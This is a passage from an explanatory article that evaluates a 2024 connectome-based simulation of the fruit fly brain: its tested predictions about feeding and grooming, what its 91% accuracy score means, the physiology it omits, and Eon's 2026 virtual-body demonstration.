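The Ir94e neurons were a harder test because nobody knew how they affected the proboscis. The model predicted that they would suppress MN9, although earlier work had suggested that they attract flies to weak salt. It also predicted that strong bitter stimulation would silence MN9 even when the sugar signal was strong, but that strong Ir94e stimulation would not.

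The researchers tested this by activating each group of neurons with light while touching the proboscis with sugar water, using 26 to 32 flies per condition. With weak sugar water (50 millimolar), activating either group reduced proboscis extension. With sugar water 20 times as concentrated, activating the bitter neurons still abolished the response, but activating the Ir94e neurons did not.

This is one of the strongest results in the study, because the model's prediction contradicted the earlier suggestion and proved correct. The difference in strength is less certain evidence, since the light may have activated the bitter neurons more strongly. The prediction also depends on treating glutamate as inhibitory.

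### Water

Sugar and water both make flies extend the proboscis, but it was unclear how far the two tastes share a pathway. The researchers adjusted the stimulation so that each taste made MN9 fire at 40 Hz. Sugar then activated 377 neurons and water activated 391, with 250 responding to both. Only two neurons responded to both sugar and bitter. This is consistent with earlier imaging, in which none of nine sugar-responsive cell types reacted to a bitter mixture.

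The model predicted that two cell types, Fudog and Zorro, would respond to water, and both did in flies. The Fudog result isn't a fully independent test of the model, because the researchers had used the known responses of Fudog and several other cell types to confirm which taste neurons in the map sense water.

The researchers then silenced 11 cell types in thirsty flies and offered them water. The model predicted that six were necessary for proboscis extension. Silencing five of these did reduce it, but silencing the sixth, G2N-1, did not. The model also predicted that the other five cell types were unnecessary, which was right for all but Usnea.

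The model may mix the sugar and water pathways more than a real fly does. In flies, G2N-1 responds to sugar but not water, yet in the model it is necessary for the response to water. Usnea responds to water but not sugar in flies, but it responds to both in the model. However, the fly results come from imaging, which can miss weak responses. Imaging had shown no response to water in two other cell types, Bract and Roundup, yet silencing either one made flies less likely to extend the proboscis to water. Shiu and colleagues note in the preprint that imaging requires bathing the brain in fluid, which changes how thirsty the fly is.

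The model also predicted that sugar and water would reinforce each other. In the preprint's example, stimulating either the sugar or the water neurons alone at 40 Hz barely affected MN9, but stimulating both made it fire strongly. The researchers tested this indirectly by silencing the sugar neurons in flies and offering them water. Fewer flies extended the proboscis.

This supports a shared pathway but only loosely tests the prediction. Silencing the sugar neurons can have an effect only if they were already active, so they presumably fire somewhat when a thirsty fly tastes water. In the model, they fire only when the researchers stimulate them or other neurons drive them.

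### Grooming the antennae

The model was also tested on the antennal grooming circuit, which is far from the circuit used to fit the synaptic weight. Each antenna contains a movement sensor called Johnston's organ. Its neurons activate two cell types in the brain, aBN1 and aBN2, which activate the descending neurons aDN1 and aDN2. Activating any of these four cell types makes a fly groom its antennae.

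The researchers stimulated 147 neurons of Johnston's organ in the model, and all four cell types responded. They then stimulated the 300 most active neurons one at a time. Apart from aDN1 itself, only four made aDN1 fire: aBN1, aDN2 and two others with very weak effects. Blocking neurons one at a time again identified aBN1 and aDN2, along with one descending neuron related to aBN2. These simulations narrowed a large network to roughly the circuit found in earlier experiments.

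The model also made a new prediction, that JO-CE neurons in Johnston's organ would strongly activate aBN1 and JO-F neurons there would not. Synapse counts alone would suggest fairly similar effects, since JO-CE neurons make 103 synapses onto aBN1 and JO-F neurons make 78. Imaging of aBN1 in at least five flies per group matched the prediction.

This is good evidence that the simulation adds something beyond a count of direct synapses. In the model, the difference comes from three neurons, probably inhibitory, that receive input from JO-F neurons and contact aBN1. When the researchers blocked these three, JO-F neurons activated aBN1 too. They have not tested this explanation in flies. Activating JO-F neurons does make real flies groom, so these neurons must be able to trigger grooming without strongly activating aBN1. The imaging does not show whether the model contains the same route.

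### Shuffling the weights

These successes could mean little if almost any network of the same size and density would link sugar to MN9. To check, the researchers randomly shuffled the connection weights while keeping the same set of values. Stimulating the sugar neurons at 100 Hz strongly activated MN9 in every run with the real weights, but in only 1 of 100 runs with shuffled weights.

The control shows that the path from sugar to MN9 depends on which connections are strong, not just on how many are. But it tests only one response, the one the researchers had used to choose the synaptic weight. They do not describe refitting this weight for the shuffled networks, some of which might have activated MN9 at a different value. They also do not report a shuffled control for bitter taste, water or grooming. A gentler shuffle that kept each neuron's total input and output the same would show more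 precisely which features of the wiring matter.

### What the 91% measures

Based on the reported percentages, about 150 of the 164 predictions were right (101 of the 106 in the screen and 49 of the other 58). A model that predicted no movement for every cell type in the screen and did equally well on the other 58 predictions would still have scored 86% overall. The 84% accuracy on those 58 is therefore a better guide to how the model performs when the answer is not usually no.

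Both percentages cover only predictions about feeding and antennal grooming, which the researchers chose partly because earlier experiments had already identified many of the neurons involved. They do not measure how accurately the model reproduces a fly's behaviour in general, including how it moves its legs, how it finds food or how long it keeps eating. A prediction can also count as correct even if the firing rate or timing is wrong. If the model makes MN9 fire at 5 Hz and a real MN9 fires at 100 Hz, the prediction is still correct as long as the proboscis moves.

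Eon described the results more loosely in its March 2026 announcement, saying that the 2024 model "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy", as quoted by Human Progress. The quoted passage does not explain how this figure was calculated. It is higher than the study's overall score, and "motor behavior" is a broad term for tests that mostly concern one segment of the proboscis.

In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg (2026), wrote that "the uploaded fly has 91% behavior accuracy" and named the 2024 model as the source of its simulated neurons. The number matches the 2024 study's score and almost certainly comes from it. But that score describes a brain model without a body, and the 2023 preprint reported it almost three years before the announcement, so it cannot measure how well Eon's virtual fly walks, steers or finds food.

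Eon Systems' technical post, published two days later, gives neither figure. TechYes' *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), a copy of a Verge article, quotes a reporter with training in animal behaviour who could not tell what the 91% meant. Alexander Bates, a Harvard neurobiologist and co-author of the 2024 study, told the reporter that Eon should compare the virtual fly with real data using "clearly defined metrics".

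Such a comparison would also need to separate the brain model's contribution from that of the body's controllers, which already produce fly-like movement. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a March 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a short script could replace the brain model and produce a similar video just by triggering grooming when there is dust, feeding when there is sugar and walking the rest of the time. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at Janelia, says in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that Eon has not published enough detail to show whether its fly is more accurate than one with a random network.

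### Phantom and the missing background activity

Activating Phantom with light makes a fly extend its proboscis, but activating it in the model has no effect on MN9. The transmitter software predicts that Phantom is inhibitory, and its strongest known link to feeding runs through another inhibitory neuron, Scapula. Scapula contacts Roundup, which lies just before the motor neurons and has a large effect on MN9.

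Shiu and colleagues suggest that Scapula normally inhibits Roundup. Activating Phantom would then silence Scapula and let Roundup activate MN9. This can't happen in the model because Scapula is already silent at baseline. The explanation also requires some other input to excite Roundup once the inhibition stops.

This explanation is plausible but untested. Recording Scapula in a resting fly would show whether it fires enough to inhibit Roundup. Phantom might instead be excitatory, in which case the transmitter prediction would be wrong. The model missed another cell type in the screen, Tentacular, which the software also predicts to be inhibitory.

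This limitation affects the screen's correct answers too. The model could only predict no movement for every inhibitory cell type in the screen, whatever its connections, so some of the model's 91 correct negatives may provide no evidence about the wiring.

### Usnea and a probable neuropeptide

The model is mostly wrong about Usnea. In flies, activating Usnea extends the proboscis, and silencing it reduces the response to both sugar and water, but the model predicts none of these effects. It correctly predicts that Usnea responds to water, but wrongly predicts that it also responds to sugar.

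In the 2023 preprint, the researchers mainly attributed the failure to the same cause as Phantom's, because the software predicts that Usnea is also inhibitory. They also mentioned that Usnea might release neuropeptides, small signalling proteins that can act on cells beyond the synapse. For the 2024 paper, they tested this idea by reducing the activity of the gene *Amontillado* in Usnea alone. Neurons need the enzyme this gene encodes to cut neuropeptides out of larger proteins.

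The reduction had the same effect on behaviour as silencing Usnea. This makes a neuropeptide the most likely explanation, although the experiment does not show which peptide is involved or which cells respond to it. Usnea may also release a fast transmitter. It synapses directly onto the sugar and water neurons, and the researchers suggest that it adjusts how strongly those neurons respond.

Changing Usnea's sign from −1 to +1 might make MN9 fire in the model, but the match could be for the wrong reason. The simulated signal would still travel only through Usnea's mapped synapses, while a neuropeptide could also reach cells that Usnea does not contact.

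## Physiology that the wiring diagram does not record

How a neuron responds to its inputs depends on its ion channels, its receptors, its shape, the chemicals around it and its recent history. Of these, the FAFB images clearly show only the shape. The 2024 brain model gives every neuron the same values for some of these properties and leaves out the rest. Shiu and colleagues list most of the omissions in their paper, including gap junctions, neurons that do not spike, neuropeptides and internal states such as hunger. Research on crabs and worms suggests that wiring limits what a circuit can do but does not fully determine its activity. A 2025 theoretical study reached a similar conclusion for simulated networks, but also found that recordings from a few neurons can remove much of the uncertainty. Some circuits seem to work even when these properties vary widely.

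### Electrical properties

A neuron's resting voltage, threshold and resistance depend largely on its ion channels, proteins in the membrane that let particular ions through. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) notes that electron microscopy captures very little about which channels and receptors a cell has. The images show how much membrane a neuron has, which is enough for a rough estimate of its capacitance, but its resistance depends on how many channels are open, which they don't show.

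Azevedo, Dickinson and colleagues (2020), in *A size principle for recruitment of Drosophila leg motor neurons*, made 11 to 15 recordings from each of three motor neurons that bend the same joint of the fly's leg. Resting voltage differed by up to 20 mV, and input resistance, which is how far the voltage shifts for a given current, differed almost fivefold. *Preserving Neural Function under Extreme Scaling* gives an input resistance for HS cells, the visual neurons with a time constant of 4.9 milliseconds. *Ectopic sodium channel expression decreases excitability of Drosophila Kenyon cells* includes only Kenyon cells with an input resistance of 800 megohms or more. The last column of the table multiplies each resistance by a current of 5 picoamps to give the voltage shift.

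| Neuron | Resting voltage | Input resistance | Voltage shift from 5 picoamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast leg motor neuron | −68 mV | 150 megohms | 0.75 mV |
| HS cell | – | 205 megohms | 1.0 mV |
| Intermediate leg motor neuron | −60 mV | 300 megohms | 1.5 mV |
| Slow leg motor neuron | −48 mV | 700 megohms | 3.5 mV |
| Kenyon cell | – | At least 800 megohms | At least 4 mV |
| Any neuron in the 2024 brain model | −52 mV | No separate value | The same in every neuron |

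Large neurons tend to have a low resistance, so each synapse changes their voltage less, but they also tend to have more synapses. The 2024 brain model includes the extra synapses but not the lower resistance, so it probably makes large neurons too easy to excite compared with small ones.

In the leg, these differences help determine the order in which the motor neurons fire. The slow neuron usually fires first and adds less than 0.1 micronewtons of force per spike, which suits posture. The fast neuron also fires during powerful movements and adds about 10 micronewtons per spike, roughly the fly's weight. If all three neurons had the same electrical properties, only differences in their inputs could produce this order. Azevedo and colleagues found that the neurons' inputs from the leg's position sensors do differ, so electrical properties and inputs probably both contribute.

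These values are harder to measure than the table suggests. The voltages for the leg neurons include a 13 mV correction for the voltage that arises where the electrode's solution meets the fluid around the cell. That correction is almost twice the 7 mV between rest and threshold in the 2024 brain model. *Signal propagation in Drosophila central neurons* (Gouwens and Wilson, 2009) found that current leaks in where the electrode seals onto projection neurons, which carry smell signals out of the antennal lobe. The true resting voltage of these neurons is therefore more negative than earlier recordings had suggested.

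Even a full list of a neuron's channels might not be enough to predict how it behaves. Sodium channels normally help a neuron fire, but in the Kenyon cell experiments, adding a sodium channel that the cells normally lack made them less excitable.

### Shape and graded signals

The images record each neuron's shape in detail, but the 2024 brain model treats each neuron as a point. In that model, two synapses on the same thin branch therefore have the same combined effect as two on opposite sides of the cell. Gouwens and Wilson tested how much position matters by modeling projection neurons from their shapes and from recordings. In their model, input to a single branch spread poorly to the rest of the cell and was too weak to match the recorded responses. The model fitted the data well only when they spread each connection over dozens of release sites on many branches.

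*Wiring variations that enable and constrain neural computation in a sensory microcircuit* describes similar models built directly from electron-microscope reconstructions. They divide each projection neuron into 14,510 to 23,502 compartments, each with its own voltage. At that level of detail, the 127,400 neurons of the 2024 brain model would need two to three billion compartments if they were all as large as projection neurons, but most fly neurons are smaller. The modeller would still have to find the membrane resistance from recordings.

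The images also don't show whether a neuron spikes. Photoreceptors and many other neurons in the fly's visual system signal with graded changes in voltage, so a small input causes a small output. In the 2024 brain model, an input that raises the voltage by 6 mV has no effect on other neurons, while one that raises it by slightly more than 7 mV causes a full spike. This error probably matters more for vision than for feeding. Some modellers do include graded signals. For example, *Inhibitory circuit motifs in Drosophila larvae generate motor program diversity and variability* (Francis, Gibeily and colleagues, 2025) uses graded synapses to model the circuit that moves a fly larva.

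### The strength of a synapse

A synapse's strength depends on how much transmitter the sending cell releases, how many receptors the receiving cell has, and what those receptors do. FlyWire records only that the synapse exists, so the 2024 brain model estimates connection strength from synapse counts.

*Synaptic counts approximate synaptic contact area in Drosophila* (Barnes, Bonnéry and Cardona, 2022) offers some indirect support for using synapse counts to estimate connection strength. In the fly larva, the number of synapses from one neuron to another accurately predicted their total contact area, for several transmitters, and other research has linked contact area to strength. But two synapses with the same area could still differ in strength if they have different receptors.

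*Wiring variations that enable and constrain neural computation in a sensory microcircuit* reports that each connection from a smell-sensing neuron to a projection neuron consists of about 23 synapses, and that one spike raises the projection neuron's voltage by about 5 mV. In the 2024 brain model, one spike through 23 synapses raises the voltage by about 1 mV (23 × 0.0433 mV). The comparison is rough because synapse counts vary with the brain and the counting method, but this variation can't easily explain a fivefold difference.

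Making every synapse five times stronger would correct this connection but disrupt the feeding circuit, for which Shiu and colleagues chose the synaptic weight. It could also make nearby synapses less realistic. When Minnick and colleagues ran the same neuron model on another fly's wiring, they had to reduce one class of synapse in the antennal lobe to 15% of its original strength to get realistic responses to odours. A single synaptic weight is unlikely to suit both kinds of synapse.

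Receptors also determine how long an effect lasts. In the antennal lobe, GABA acts through one kind of receptor for tens of milliseconds and through another for hundreds. The 2024 brain model uses a decay time of 5 milliseconds for every synapse. Real synapses can also weaken or strengthen during a burst of spikes. Those from smell-sensing neurons to projection neurons weaken markedly when the sending neuron fires fast. In the model, every spike at a given synapse adds the same amount of input.

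### Signals outside chemical synapses

A gap junction joins two neurons directly, so ions flow from one into the other without a transmitter. Most gap junctions pass signals in both directions. A fall in voltage also crosses the junction, so an inhibited neuron can quieten its partner. The two membranes are only about 2 to 4 nanometres apart, no more than one pixel in the FAFB images, and there are no vesicles or T-bars for software to recognise. FlyWire therefore includes only chemical synapses. Dorkenwald and colleagues expect that mapping gap junctions will require higher-resolution images.

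The 2024 brain model has no gap junctions. In living flies, gap junctions help the giant fiber, a descending neuron that triggers the escape jump, drive the motor neuron of the jump muscle. Minnick and colleagues could not reproduce this step from chemical synapses alone.

Neuromodulators, including dopamine and many neuropeptides, are even harder to represent, partly because they can change a neuron's responses for seconds or longer. The images show the dense-core vesicles that often hold neuropeptides, but they don't show which peptide is inside or which cells have receptors for it.

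The 2024 brain model can't properly include neuromodulation unless its thresholds or synaptic strengths can change during a run. It leaves out neuropeptides, which is probably why its prediction for the neuron Usnea is wrong.

### Ongoing activity, hunger and learning

Of the three leg motor neurons that Azevedo and colleagues compared, the slow one fires about 30 times per second even when the fly is still, while the other two are silent. A chemically preserved brain doesn't show these resting rates, and the 2024 brain model sets the resting rate of every neuron to zero.

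Hunger changes a fly's response to the same food. In earlier experiments, Shiu and colleagues found that hunger acts mainly on the sugar-sensing neurons and some of the neurons they contact, and that thirst adjusts the water-sensing neurons. A hungry fly and a fed one could have identical wiring diagrams. A user of the 2024 brain model could imitate part of hunger's effect by making the sugar-sensing neurons fire faster. But the model has no setting for the effect on the neurons they contact, because all neurons share the same threshold and synaptic weight.

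A fly learns to avoid an odour when dopamine arrives while the odour is activating its Kenyon cells. This pairing weakens the synapses from those cells onto the mushroom body's output neurons. The fly in the FAFB images was seven days old and had presumably learned something, but a synapse can weaken without disappearing, so a synapse count may miss the change. The 2024 brain model cannot learn, because its synaptic strengths never change. Its voltages and synaptic inputs also fade quickly, so the network is practically back in its starting state within a fifth of a second after its neurons stop firing. Asis, and separately Minnick and colleagues, had to add a learning rule to make their networks learn.

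### The same wiring can produce different activity

These gaps are harder to tolerate because there is evidence that wiring does not largely determine activity. The classic example is the crab's stomatogastric ganglion, a group of about 30 neurons that control stomach movements. Researchers have known its wiring for decades. *From the connectome to brain function* (Bargmann and Marder, 2013) describes how neuromodulators can make the ganglion produce different rhythms without adding or removing a connection, and how some of its neurons can switch from one rhythm to another. A map of the ganglion shows which neurons can influence one another, but not which rhythm it will produce.

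Conversely, neurons with very different channels can behave in much the same way, which researchers call degeneracy. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) analyses networks whose wiring is fixed and whose neurons have adjustable internal properties. It explains that a circuit can keep working even when its neurons' properties vary, but that two neurons that behave alike on their own may respond quite differently to the same change. A model could therefore match a neuron's normal activity and still be wrong about the effects of activating or silencing it, and predicting those effects is the main purpose of the 2024 brain model.

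The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* allows a more direct test, since it has only 302 neurons and biologists published a map of its wiring in 1986. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi and colleagues activated individual neurons in the worm's head with light and imaged the responses of the others, covering 23,433 pairs. The measured signals differed from the predictions of models based on anatomy. Experiments with mutants showed that part of the difference came from neuropeptides and similar signals, which sometimes acted in less than a second between neurons with no direct connection.

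Shiu and colleagues cite the worm results as a reason to expect poor predictions in circuits with extensive neuromodulation. But models that work poorly in the worm might do better in the fly, because most worm neurons do not fire the kind of spikes that many fly neurons do.

Louis Scheffer and Ian Meinertzhagen, who both worked on the hemibrain, made the same general point in a 2021 review, *A connectome is not enough*. The review sets out what other data researchers would need to build an integrated model of the fly's brain.

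### How recordings reduce the uncertainty

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, asked how much a connectome reveals when the properties of its neurons are unknown. They simulated pairs of networks, in which a "teacher" stands for a real brain and a "student" has the same wiring. The student starts without the teacher's neuron properties, such as each neuron's gain (how steeply its activity rises with its input) and bias (a constant added to its input). They adjusted the student until it matched recordings from some of the teacher's neurons, then checked whether it also predicted the activity of the others.

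In a simple network of this type, the activity r of neuron i is

r_i = φ(a_i × Σ_j w_ij r_j + b_i)

Here w_ij is the strength of the connection from j to i, a_i is the gain, b_i is the bias, and φ is a fixed curve, such as one that sets negative values to zero. The connectome provides w_ij but not a_i or b_i.

In the toy network from earlier sections, changing B's gain can switch C on or off even though the wiring stays the same. A contacts B with a strength of +7 and C with +2, and B contacts C with −5. A's activity is 1 and all biases are zero. If B's gain is 0.1, its activity is 0.7, and C's total input is 2 − 5 × 0.7, or −1.5, so C is silent. If B's gain is 0.05, its activity is 0.35, C's input is +0.25, and C becomes active.

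Suppose researchers record A and C but not B, and already know how C responds to its input. If A's activity is 1 and C's total input is 0.25, then 2 − 5 × r_B = 0.25, so B's activity must be 0.35. Without the connectome, they would not know the 2 or the −5, and many values for B would fit. In the actual problem, C's gain and bias are also unknown, so the student has to learn them from how activity changes over time.

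Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found that a student network trained on the activity of a small number of neurons could predict the activity of the others well above chance. Without the connectome, the student failed. They tested the approach on several networks, including two based on fly connectomes: a circuit that controls movement in the larva and the adult's head-direction circuit.

The number of recordings needed depended on the dimensionality of the network's activity, not on how many neurons it had. Dimensionality is roughly the number of independent patterns needed to describe the activity. If the activity of a thousand neurons always rises and falls together, there is one such pattern, so one good recording could reveal a lot about the other 999. The theory also estimates which neurons would be most useful to record.

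In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, a talk on the same theory, Beiran adds that the connectome is often not enough to predict neural activity, even when the network is known to perform a particular task. Two networks with the same wiring could perform the same task with different internal activity. Correctly predicting that sugar makes a fly extend its proboscis therefore doesn't show that the simulated neurons in between fire as they do in a real fly.

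These results probably make the problem look easier than it is in a real brain. The student uses the same kind of equations as the teacher and has an accurate copy of its wiring. FlyWire's synapse counts contain errors, its map lacks gap junctions, and real neurons are more complicated than the model neurons in either network. Activity across a whole fly brain during natural behaviour could also have a much higher dimensionality than activity in a single circuit.

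### Circuits that tolerate wrong values

The head-direction circuit is the best-known fly circuit that does not need precise values. Its neurons form a functional ring, with one active patch that moves around as the fly turns. Nearby neurons support each other's activity, and inhibition suppresses the rest of the ring. The patch can persist as long as these two effects stay roughly balanced. This would explain why Kakaria and de Bivort's model tolerated moderate changes to one class of synapse, but rarely large changes to all of them.

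In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) fixed a network's connections to match the fly's visual wiring, then trained the unknown properties of its neurons and synapses until it could detect motion. They did not fit the network to recordings of neural activity, yet its predictions agreed with the results of 26 studies. They also found that the method works better when the wiring is sparse, meaning each neuron contacts only a small share of the others.

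This seems to conflict with Beiran's point that knowing the wiring and the task is often not enough to determine neural activity. Sparse wiring may explain much of the difference, because fewer possible routes leave fewer ways to perform the task. The 2024 brain model's successes fit this pattern, since most involve strong routes from the senses to a motor or descending neuron. Its untested predictions are probably less reliable where the outcome depends on a close balance of excitation and inhibition, on timing, or on the fly's internal state.

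### Measuring or inferring the missing values

The most direct approach is to record from each type of neuron. Researchers can find the same cell type in fly after fly, which makes this easier and lets them apply the results to the map. *A lightweight data-driven spiking neuronal network model of Drosophila olfactory nervous system* models part of the smell pathway with neurons that match recordings from projection neurons, Kenyon cells, mushroom body output neurons and four groups of local neurons. There were no recordings to match for APL, a large neuron that inhibits the Kenyon cells.

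FlyWire has more than 8,400 cell types. Recording each type ten times, about as often as Azevedo and colleagues recorded each leg neuron, would take more than 84,000 recordings. Each recording would be of the fly in only one state.

Researchers can instead combine several kinds of data and use software to find values that fit. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* takes the positions of chemical synapses and gap junctions from the worm's connectome, and estimates the signs and strengths of the synapses from brain-wide calcium imaging and electrical recordings. The model switches at random between the activity patterns for forward and backward movement, as the worm's neurons do. Francis and colleagues also used calcium imaging to constrain their model of the fly larva.

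Another method infers a neuron's channel densities from the timing of its spikes. *Fast reconstruction of degenerate populations of conductance-based neuron models from spike times* (2025) demonstrates it on two standard model neurons, a stomatogastric ganglion neuron with seven kinds of channel and a dopamine-releasing neuron with six. The method returns many sets of densities, because very different sets can produce the same spikes.

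Computing power is becoming less of an obstacle. *Jaxley* describes software that trained a network of 64 detailed neurons to recognise handwritten digits by adjusting about 55,000 channel densities and 51,000 synaptic strengths. If all fly neurons of the same type shared a threshold and a time constant, 8,400 types would need only 16,800 values. It is harder to find enough data to choose between the many sets of values that would fit.

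Zanichelli and colleagues argue that passive recordings often cannot settle this, and that researchers must also activate or silence particular neurons and measure the effects. This is consistent with Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, because several sets of neuron properties may predict the same undisturbed activity, and activating or silencing neurons can show which sets are wrong. Zanichelli and colleagues also recommend expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue so that a light microscope can resolve synapses while fluorescent labels mark particular proteins. This could add receptors and channels to future maps.

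Lappalainen and colleagues' approach needs no recordings for training, but it requires researchers to know what the circuit is for. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, the neuroscientist Ila Fiete calls the first results of this kind promising and says the challenge is to extend them to a whole brain, where the function of most circuits is unknown. Researchers can no longer record from the fly in the FAFB images, so any measured values added to its map must come from other flies.

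## March 2026: Eon connects the brain model to a virtual body

The 2024 brain model had no body. In March 2026, Eon connected it to a virtual fly in a simulated arena, so that its actions could change its sensory input. FlyWire's wiring helps determine when the fly turns, speeds up, grooms and feeds. Separate controllers determine how its legs move, and Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly the brain model drives these controllers. Eon also added a published model of the fly's visual system, which uses wiring from other image volumes and barely affects the fly's behavior. The company's chief executive called the result "a real uploaded animal", but one of its own advisers and several scientists objected to the word "uploaded".

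### The announcement

Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of Eon, posted the video on X in early March. He called it the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors", according to the Verge article that TechYes copied. Michael Andregg, the chief executive, posted another version on 8 March, and the company published its technical description two days later. Eon names five people who did the work, including Philip Shiu, the first author of the 2024 study.

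Andregg wrote that the fly works with "only 4 things": the graph of connections, weights based on synapse counts, a map of excitatory and inhibitory neurons, and leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. This is a fair summary of the brain model, though it omits the borrowed parameters and the fitted synaptic weight. It also omits much of the virtual fly, which needs a body, controllers for its legs, and rules that connect them to the brain.

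A month later, in the Gizmodo article *Could This AI-Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind-Uploading?*, Wright quoted Wissner-Gross as writing that the video shows neither an animation nor "a reinforcement learning policy mimicking biology". Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and reward, and Eon does not report using it. However, other kinds of machine learning produced the system's walking controllers and visual model.

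Wright also reported Eon's claim that the virtual neurons match the firing of real ones with 95% accuracy. The 2024 study did not measure this, since it mostly tested yes-or-no predictions. Eon next plans to simulate a mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons, roughly 500 times as many as FlyWire's map. The company expects to do this within two years.

### The loop, step by step

The program calculates the brain model's response to the current sensory input over 15 milliseconds of simulated time, moves the body for 15 milliseconds, and then starts again. It does this about 67 times per simulated second, which Eon says may be too slow for some behaviours. Flight, which the simulation does not include, would probably be one of them, because a fruit fly beats its wings about 200 times per second, or three times in 15 milliseconds.

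When the virtual fly's leg or proboscis touches a taste cue, the program activates taste neurons in the brain model. These cues are invisible in the video and lead the fly to slices of banana. Virtual dust activates the movement-sensing neurons of the antennae. The neurons and their connections come from FlyWire, and earlier lab work showed what they respond to. Eon had to choose how fast they fire for a given amount of sugar or dust.

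Differences between the two sides of the map also matter more when the fly steers by taste. Shiu and colleagues usually stimulated only the left sugar neurons, but a fly that compares the taste on its two sides needs both sets. If one set has more of its branches attached, equal amounts of sugar on both sides could still make the virtual fly turn.

The brain model then runs for 15 milliseconds, or 150 steps if Eon kept the published version's 0.1-millisecond step. The wiring comes from FlyWire, and the equations and other parameters come from the 2024 study. In the feeding pathway that Shiu and colleagues had mapped earlier, a signal crosses four synapses between a taste neuron and a motor neuron. The synaptic delays total 7.2 milliseconds, and each neuron on the way also needs time to reach its threshold, so a response to sugar may take more than one exchange to reach MN9.

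The program reads the brain model's output from only a handful of neurons. DNa01 and DNa02 control turning, oDN1 controls forward speed, aDN1 triggers grooming, and MN9 triggers feeding. The first four are types of descending neuron. Other laboratories had already linked all five types to these behaviours.

Eon describes the mapping from firing to movement as "somewhat arbitrarily chosen by hand", and its post includes no formula. In a simple version, the program could subtract the left DNa02's firing rate from the right one's and multiply the difference by a fixed number. If the right neuron fires 20 more spikes per second than the left, a multiplier of 2 would turn the fly at 40 degrees per second, and a multiplier of 10 would turn it at 200. The fly would take a different path through the arena in each case, despite having the same wiring and initial brain activity.

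The short exchanges complicate this step because a neuron that fires 40 times per second produces an average of only 0.6 spikes in 15 milliseconds. A single exchange will usually contain one spike or none. To move smoothly, the fly needs either a readout that averages over several exchanges or a controller that smooths abrupt commands.

The virtual body is NeuroMechFly, which Pavan Ramdya's group developed at EPFL, a Swiss university. It has 87 independent joints, and its shape comes from an X-ray scan of a real fly. MuJoCo, a general-purpose physics engine, calculates the forces and contacts. Controllers turn a command such as "walk forward" into movements of individual joints. For walking, Eon slightly modified existing NeuroMechFly controllers that had been trained to imitate how flies walk.

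**Updating the senses.** The movement changes what the fly touches and sees, and the program uses the new sensory input to start the next exchange.

| Step | From FlyWire's connectome | From other published work | Set by Eon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste and dust activate sensory neurons | The neurons and their connections | What each neuron senses | How strongly each stimulus activates them |
| The brain model runs | Synapse counts and predicted transmitters | Equations, borrowed parameters and fitted synaptic weight | The 15-millisecond exchange |
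| The program reads the outputs | Each output neuron's inputs within the brain | The behaviour linked to each neuron | Which neurons to read and how strongly they act |
| The body moves | Nothing | NeuroMechFly's body and controllers, and MuJoCo | Slight changes to the walking controllers |
| The senses update | Nothing | NeuroMechFly's simulated senses | The arena, with its food and dust |

Eon's post does not specify some choices that could greatly affect the behaviour in the video. In the published brain model, every neuron is silent until something stimulates it, yet Eon describes a fly that wanders until it detects food. That wandering could come from constant sensory stimulation or from a default setting in the controllers. The fly also stops walking when it grooms. Inhibition in the brain model might silence oDN1, or the program might give grooming priority. In both cases, the wiring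 would contribute more to the behaviour under the first explanation than under the second.

### Why the missing nerve cord forces this design

In a living fly, DNa02's spikes travel through the neck to the ventral nerve cord, where thousands of neurons combine such commands with signals from the legs and coordinate the muscles. FAFB includes neither the nerve cord nor the leg motor neurons, so the brain model cannot simulate how those spikes move the legs.

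Andregg calls this a limitation in his announcement. He says Eon could not trace the motor neurons because nobody had scanned the body. The simulation therefore has to move the legs another way until Eon scans both brain and body, which he says it plans to do.

Feeding is least affected by the problem, because the path from the mouthparts to MN9 lies within the imaged brain. But Eon still had to decide how MN9's firing moves the virtual proboscis. In a real fly, MN9 lifts only the largest segment of the proboscis, so the demonstration uses one motor neuron type in place of the several that a fly uses to extend its proboscis and eat.

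The missing nerve cord also affects the input. Nerves from the legs enter the nervous system through the cord, so the map lacks part of the route from a taste sensor on a leg to the brain. Eon bypasses this gap by activating taste neurons in the brain directly. Eon describes only taste, touch on the antennae and vision as inputs, so the brain model apparently receives no signals about leg position or movement.

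Eon compares its output neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, which let an observer predict much of what the car will do without simulating the engine. The comparison is reasonable, but it also shows why smooth walking is poor evidence for the brain model. A car's engine and suspension work the same way whoever is driving. EPFL's *Simulating how fruit flies see, smell, and navigate* (2024) describes how NeuroMechFly could already follow a smell to its source, avoid obstacles and cross rough ground, more than a year before Eon's video. Only the timing and direction of the commands in the demonstration could provide evidence about the wiring.

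The commands also come from very few neurons. If each of the four descending types has one neuron on each side of the brain, Eon reads eight of the 1,303 descending neurons in the map, or about 0.6%. The company says it has tried a few others, including the giant fiber, which triggers the escape jump. It cites research in which neurons that seemed to command a behaviour worked by recruiting many other descending neurons. The brain model may reproduce some of this recruitment because it includes the connections within the brain, but recruited neurons that the program does not read have no effect on the virtual body.

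The integration was still incomplete in March. In the brain model without a body, neurons that respond to an approaching object activate neurons that trigger escape, but Eon says it has not yet implemented escape in the virtual body.

### The visual model and its separate wiring

Eon used the model by Lappalainen and colleagues, not the 2024 brain model, to calculate what the virtual fly sees. The Lappalainen model covers 64 cell types involved in detecting motion, with 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. Its wiring does not come from FAFB.

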